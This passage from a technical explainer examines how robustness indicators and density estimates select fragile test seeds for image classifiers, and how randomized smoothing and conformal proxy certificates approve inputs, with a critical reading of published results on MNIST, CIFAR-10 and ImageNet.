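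The threshold doesn't carry over to a retrained network, even if the ranking does so perfectly. In the MNIST calculation, a network with a shift one standard deviation above average has about 13% of its images within 0.007 of the boundary, and one with a shift one standard deviation below average has about 81%. A detector trained to flag fragile images on the more robust network would flag the same 13% on the less robust network. All of those images would be fragile, but the detector would miss five out of every six fragile images.

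## Acting on a signal: what to test and what to approve untested

A tester can use a robustness indicator to decide which regions to search for failures. An operator can use one to decide which inputs to accept without a search, but then the fragile regions it misses matter much more.

### Ranking seeds by fragility and frequency

Huang and colleagues want test seeds that are both fragile and typical of the images a classifier will meet in use. They select them in four steps:

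1. For each image in the test set, estimate how common such images are and compute one robustness indicator.
2. Rescale both numbers to the same range.
3. Multiply them.
4. Take the k images with the highest products, where k depends on the test budget.

The estimate of how common an image is starts with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Huang and colleagues used eight numbers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, four for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and 32 for CelebA. The encoder gives each training image i a position μ_i in this compressed space and a spread h_i. Kernel density estimation then places a bell curve K of width h_i around each position and averages the n curves:

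density(z) = (1/n) Σ K(z − μ_i; h_i).

An image gets a high density if its own position z has many training images nearby.

This density predicts use only if users supply images like those in the training set. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that developers usually collect training data balanced across classes, even if some classes are rare in use. The compressed positions also capture little of what some pictures show. The encoder's clusters of positions matched the true classes with a score of 0.57 on MNIST, 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.01 on SVHN, on a scale from 0 to 1. In SVHN's photographs of house numbers, a high density may therefore reflect common colours and lighting more than common digits.

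The reason for multiplying comes from a formula for reliability. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into small regions and write the overall misclassification rate as

Σ q_i (1 − R_i),

where q_i is the probability that the next input falls in region i and 1 − R_i is the region's failure share. Each product in the sum is one region's contribution to the misclassification rate. Ranking regions by this product would direct the tester to the ones that cause the most errors in use.

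Using an indicator in place of the failure share can change the ranking, because the two are on different scales. Suppose region A has a density of 0.04 and a failure share of e⁻¹⁰, and region B has a density of 0.004 and a failure share of e⁻². B contributes about 300 times as much to the misclassification rate. But if the rescaled indicator is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, the products of density and indicator are 0.02 and 0.0036, so A ranks first. Failure shares span dozens of orders of magnitude, and rescaling the indicator to lie between 0 and 1 compresses that range, so density affects the ranking far more than it would in the formula. The ranking is better read as a compromise between testing dense regions and testing fragile ones than as an estimate of where errors come from.

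A small separation suggests fragility, so the separation indicator needs to be inverted before it is multiplied by density. Otherwise, common, robust images would rank highest. The published steps don't mention an inversion, and there is more than one way to do it, as these invented seeds show.

| Seed | Density | Separation | Density × separation | Density × (1 − separation) | Density ÷ separation |
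|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and fragile | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 9 |
| Common and robust | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Rare and very fragile | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 10 |

Both inversions correct the main error, but division ranks the rare seed first, while subtraction ranks it barely above the robust one. Huang and colleagues must have inverted the score in some way, because the seeds they selected were much less robust than random ones.

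### How often searches succeeded

Huang and colleagues selected 100 seeds per network using density and separation, and compared them with 100 random seeds. They searched each seed's region with three methods. Projected gradient descent took ten steps. A genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs, started from 1,000 random points in the region and repeatedly combined and altered the most promising ones. Coverage-guided testing added random noise to the seed and tried to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. The table gives the average success rate over ten ordinarily trained networks per dataset.

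| Search | Seeds | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Random | 42.2% | 100% | 95.1% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | Selected | 78.5% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Genetic algorithm | Random | 20.8% | 99.9% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Genetic algorithm | Selected | 67.6% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage-guided testing | Random | 0.02% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
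| Coverage-guided testing | Selected | 3.0% | 48.5% | 13.8% | 44.9% | 28.6% |

The success rate is defined as a share of seeds, but 0.02% is too small to be an average over 100 seeds on each of ten networks. For coverage-guided testing, the figure is probably the share of generated images that were adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack succeeded around every seed, so no selection method could have improved its success rate. Coverage-guided testing searches almost at random, so its success depends on how common failures are around the seed. Its success rate tripled on the selected seeds because failures were more common around them. Selecting seeds raises the success rate when many seeds have no failures nearby or when the search is too weak to find the ones that exist.

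If the search method is weak, improving it may be simpler than ranking seeds. On CIFAR-10, coverage-guided testing took about 1,800 seconds on the selected seeds and found far fewer failures than the gradient attack found around random seeds in about nine seconds. A tester with access to gradients would have no reason to rank seeds there, unless they also wanted failures typical of real use.

Even the MNIST gain may partly reflect a weak attack. Its ten steps of 2/255 each could change a pixel by at most 0.078, while the region's radius was 0.1. If the attack started at the seed, it could not reach the edge of the region. In a separate experiment, AutoAttack succeeded on 78.7% of random MNIST seeds, almost exactly the rate the weaker attack achieved on selected seeds.

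A benefit is more likely in adversarially trained networks, because many of their regions withstand strong attacks. Huang and colleagues compared attacks on random seeds with their genetic algorithm run on selected seeds.

| Dataset | AutoAttack, random seeds | Genetic algorithm, selected seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.9% | 36.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.8% | 90.3% |
| SVHN | 50.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.9% | 86.5% |
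| CelebA | 40.5% | 96.8% |

They conclude that their testing method copes better with adversarial training than the attacks do. But the seeds probably explain most of the difference, because on ordinary networks the genetic algorithm was never clearly more successful than the gradient attack from the same seeds. If so, seed selection about doubled the success rate on CIFAR-10, close to the maximum possible 2.4-fold gain. The comparison can't confirm this because it changes both the seeds and the search. Some of the figures also look unreliable. The one-step and ten-step attacks on CIFAR-10 have identical success rates and image-quality scores, to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

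Mislabelled seeds are unlikely to explain the gains. The SVHN networks mislabel 5.1% of test images, and nearly all small variants of a mislabelled image would count as failures. Coverage-guided testing had a success rate of only 1.4% around random SVHN seeds, so Huang and colleagues must have excluded most mislabelled images. They also say they removed incorrectly labelled seeds where necessary when comparing networks before and after adversarial training.

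### Whether the indicator caused the gain

These experiments measured success rates only for random seeds and for seeds chosen by density and separation together, so they don't show how well either score works alone. Testing that requires two more groups of seeds, one chosen by density alone and one by separation alone, and the same search on all four groups.

In the robustness measurements on CIFAR-10, the average logarithm of the failure share rose from −13.8 for random seeds to −2.5 for selected ones. If the logarithms are natural, the typical failure share rose from about one in a million to 8%. The selected seeds also had 12 times the density of random ones, but there is no obvious reason why common images should be so much more fragile than others. Separation therefore probably explains most of the increase, though this evidence is indirect.

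But density could contribute indirectly. If the densest part of the compressed space holds mostly one class, and the network is fragile on that class, choosing by density alone would also produce fragile seeds. Density rose 3.5-fold to 12-fold, so the selection moved a long way towards the peaks, where images are likely to resemble one another. A breakdown of the selected seeds by class would show whether density contributed this way, and whether the tester was finding many different failures or the same one repeatedly.

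As a further argument for their selection, Huang and colleagues retrained MNIST and SVHN networks on the adversarial examples they had found and measured the networks' accuracy on new ones.

| Source of adversarial examples | Dataset | 5,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their full method | MNIST | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | MNIST | 84.1% | 90.5% |
| Their full method | SVHN | 86.9% | 91.3% |
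| Projected gradient descent | SVHN | 72.9% | 70.1% |

The 5,000 examples came from 1,000 seeds and the 50,000 from 10,000 seeds. Because the smaller set did nearly as well as the larger one, Huang and colleagues conclude that their selection is more efficient than random choice. But the gradient attack, which normally uses random seeds, also gained little from the extra examples and did slightly worse on SVHN. The small difference between the two columns therefore shows diminishing returns, which may be unrelated to how the seeds were chosen. The higher accuracy in the first and third rows is stronger evidence for the selection, but the full method also generates its examples differently.

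### Predicting errors and predicting fragility

DeepGini and distance-based surprise adequacy predict which images a classifier mislabels, which is not the same as predicting which correct labels are easily upset. DeepGini measures uncertainty from the class probabilities p_i:

DeepGini = 1 − Σ p_i².

Gini impurity is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it is 0.46. Testers use it to choose which unlabelled images a person should label first, since uncertain predictions are more often wrong.

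Distance-based surprise adequacy is the same ratio of feature distances used as a baseline for the trained predictors. If an input lies 6 from the nearest training image with the same label, and that image lies 3 from the nearest image with a different label, the score is 6 / 3 = 2. This means the input is unusually far from its own class compared with the gap between classes.

Both scores, like the logit margin, leave out the slope, so either can flag a blurred image on which the network is equally unsure throughout the region. Huang and colleagues used both scores to choose seeds on four datasets besides CIFAR-10. The table gives the average logarithm of the failure share, where values closer to zero mean more fragile regions.

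| Dataset | Random | Surprise adequacy | DeepGini | Density and separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −64.7 | −64.6 | −65.2 | −22.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −15.0 | −15.7 | −15.3 | −1.2 |
| SVHN | −53.3 | −53.4 | −53.6 | −8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | −13.8 | −14.3 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| CelebA | −17.7 | −17.3 | −17.3 | −1.6 |

Seeds chosen by DeepGini or surprise adequacy were about as robust as random seeds on all five datasets. Huang and colleagues say that these scores are designed to find misclassified images, which are usually unlike the training data. That explains why the chosen seeds had low density, but not why they were about as robust as random ones.

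The DeepGini result is surprising because the score is closely related to signals that do work. With two classes and a predicted probability of s, DeepGini equals 2s(1 − s), which is the confidence factor in the gradient indicator. In this case, the gradient indicator is DeepGini multiplied by a slope, and it correlated with the failure share at 0.60 or more on every dataset. With two classes, DeepGini also ranks images in exactly the same order as the logit margin, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margin ranked images well for most adversarially trained networks.

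Differences between the experiments could account for some of this:

- Huang and colleagues used ordinarily trained networks here, and Ngnawé and colleagues used adversarially trained ones.
- The first experiment measured failure shares and the second measured input margins, which can rank the same regions differently.
- Huang and colleagues looked at 100 chosen seeds, while Ngnawé and colleagues compared the order of whole test sets. A score can order most images well and still do badly at one end.

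The training and the measure don't seem to be enough, though. Kalita and Singh also used ordinary networks and a measure close to the failure share, and still found a moderate correlation with the logit margin.

The size of the effect also suggests a different explanation. The 100 most uncertain of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images should have nearly tied logits, so they should be close to a decision boundary unless the logits are almost flat around them. Under the linear approximation of Han and colleagues, a failure share of e⁻¹⁴·⁸ corresponds to a boundary about five standard deviations away. If the logit margin is 0.05 at an uncertain seed and 10 at a typical one, both can be five standard deviations from the boundary only if the slope is 200 times smaller at the uncertain seed. Slopes would have to be that small around most of the chosen seeds.

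The way Huang and colleagues chose the seeds may therefore explain the result better than any property of uncertainty. They repeated the selection 100 times to reduce sampling noise, but taking the top 100 from a fixed ranking gives the same seeds every time. The procedure must have included randomness that the paper doesn't describe, such as ranking only a random subset of images. It is less likely that they reversed the ranking and chose the most confident images, because the chosen seeds had low densities, as uncertain images should.

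It is also unclear how they computed separation. They define the prediction loss as a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, but they report average losses of up to 52. They must have used logits for the loss and may have used them for separation too. Separation based on logits would not saturate on confident images, so it could have ranked those images better than DeepGini. That difference would not explain why DeepGini failed on the most uncertain images, where probabilities don't saturate.

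The experiment is therefore weak evidence that uncertainty is useless for finding fragile regions. A more informative test would choose 100 correctly labelled seeds by logit margin on the same networks and measure their failure shares with the same tool.

### Certificates from noise

An operator who wants to accept an input without searching its region can use a certificate. Exact verifiers are too slow for large networks, but randomized smoothing works for any classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and returns the label that the classifier gives the copies most often. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier defined by this majority vote, not to the original classifier.

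Smoothing gives a guarantee because small changes to the image hardly change the cloud of noisy copies around it. If some event happens on a proportion p of noisy copies of an image, then moving the image by a Euclidean distance of r can raise that proportion to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

and can lower it to no less than the same expression with a minus sign. As before, Φ is the normal distribution function. The limits hold for every classifier. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next has p_B, the vote can't change within a distance of

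(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, this distance is 0.42.

The operator has to estimate p_A by running the classifier repeatedly and counting the results, then use a cautious lower limit to allow for chance. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran the classifier 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to certify it. This is practical for a sample of images but not for every image that a busy system receives.

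### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy certificate uses one run instead of 1,950. It approves an image if the classifier's score for the chosen label on a single noisy copy is above a threshold. The guarantee covers how often the system approves an image after an attacker has changed its label, averaged over future images, so an approval doesn't prove anything about an individual image.

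The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping an average error rate below a limit α. It requires n calibration images that are exchangeable with future ones, meaning that the order in which all the images arrive carries no information. A random sample from the images the system will receive satisfies this, and the images need no true labels. The calibration works as follows:

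1. Run the full certificate on every calibration image and note which ones it fails to certify.
2. Add one random draw of noise to each image and record the classifier's score for the label.
3. Count the uncertified images whose score is above a candidate threshold. These are the errors.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the number of errors is within the allowance.

If no attacker interferes, the allowance is the largest number of errors for which

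(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next image as an error, which makes the rule slightly cautious. With 999 calibration images and a 5% limit, (errors + 1)/1,000 can be at most 0.05, so the operator can allow up to 49 errors.

An attacker can move a future image by up to r to raise its chance of approval. The smoothing limit shows by how much, so the operator reduces α in advance to compensate:

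(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(α) is −1.645 and r/σ is 0.28. The reduced limit is Φ(−1.925), or about 2.7%, which allows 26 errors among 999 images. (The reduction works for averages as well as for single images because the smoothing limit is a concave function of p, so raising every image's probability can't raise the average by more than the formula says.)

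The table shows how the allowance shrinks as the radius grows, and gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500 calibration images, so the allowances for 999 images are only illustrations.

| Radius | Reduced limit | Errors allowed in 999 | Certified by smoothing | Approved by proxy | Approved but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 49 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% |
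| 0.14 | 2.7% | 26 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 14 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 3 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | None possible | 45.54% | None | None |

At a radius of 0.75, the result would be 1/1,000 even with zero errors, which is above the limit, so the operator would need about 1,200 calibration images before the rule could approve anything.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because the calibration counts errors directly. A better score lets the operator approve more images. At a radius of 0.14, smoothing failed to certify 29.94% of the images. If the score were unrelated to certification, the same proportion of approved images would be uncertified, and the operator could approve only about 9% of all images while staying within 2.7%. The method actually approved 56.11%, which shows that the score on one noisy copy is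 a good guide to whether smoothing would certify the image. An operator could use another robustness indicator instead, provided they compute it on the noisy copy.

Including the 50 runs for the label, the proxy takes 51 runs per image at a radius of 0.14, 39 times fewer than the 2,000 for smoothing. Calibrating on 500 images takes a million runs, which the proxy makes up for after about 510 images. Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe a fallback, running the full certificate on every image the proxy rejects. This accepts 72.35% of the images and takes an average of 829 runs per image. That average is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images. At the 56.11% approval rate, it would reject 43.9%, and the average would be about 907 runs.

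The fallback accepts more images than smoothing alone because it keeps the 2.29% that the proxy approved without a certificate. It therefore recovers images that the proxy wrongly rejected but does not correct the proxy's wrong approvals.

LipNeXt, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes, also gives a guarantee in one run, with a certificate for each individual image. At the same radius, it correctly labels and certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 48.53% for the proxy. An operator who can choose the network may prefer LipNeXt's stronger guarantee, even with fewer approvals. Smoothing and its proxy are more useful when the operator must work with an existing classifier.

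The radius of 0.14 is also very small for an ImageNet picture, which usually has about 150,000 colour values. A Euclidean change of 0.14 spread evenly over them alters each by less than a tenth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Attacks on ImageNet networks often change each value by up to four steps, so a proxy approval at this radius is almost no evidence of resistance to them.

### Why an average does not vouch for one region

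The 5% limit applies to all future images, including those the proxy rejects, so the share of approved images with changed labels can be higher. It can reach 9% at a radius of 0.14, where the proxy approves 56% of images, and 17% at 0.5, where it approves 29%. The measured rates were much lower, and many images without a certificate are robust anyway. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.12, the proxy wrongly approved 0.7% of them.

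An average can also hide large differences between images. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.12, about 6% of all approved images had no certificate, but the proportion varied by class.

| Class | Approved | Approved but not certified, share of all images | Uncertified share of approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
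| Deer | 25.4% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

The reduced limit was 2.97%, so trucks and deer exceeded it even though the average over the ten classes did not. Error rates varied even more by score. Among images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold, the error rate was 10% to 11%, while in the top tenth of scores it was 0.1%. An operator who sees that an image barely passed knows its risk is about 100 times that of an image in the top tenth, but the guarantee is the same for both.

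This matters more if someone can choose which images to submit. The guarantee covers changes to each image within the radius, but it assumes that the unaltered images are drawn the same way as the calibration sample. Someone who submits only pictures of deer, or only images that score just above the threshold, can get a much higher rate of false approvals without breaking any of the smoothing limits. An ordinary change in what users photograph could have the same effect. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on recent images when the inputs shift.

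The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. With 500 calibration images and a reduced limit of 2.97%, the error rate averaged 2.80% across sets, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. If these rates are roughly normally distributed, about two in five sets produce a threshold whose error rate is above the limit. Using 5,000 images reduces the standard deviation to 0.34 points, but the average error rate also moves closer to the limit, so the error rate still often exceeds it slightly.

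Setting a separate threshold for each class would control the average within each class, but it takes much more calibration. At a radius of 0.14, the rule needs at least 36 images per class before it can approve anything, and with 36 it allows no errors. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the operator would have to run the full certificate on at least 36,000 images, which takes 72 million runs of the classifier. The result would still be an average over all the images of a class that the system receives, such as all the deer. For one particular deer, the operator has to run the full certificate on that image.
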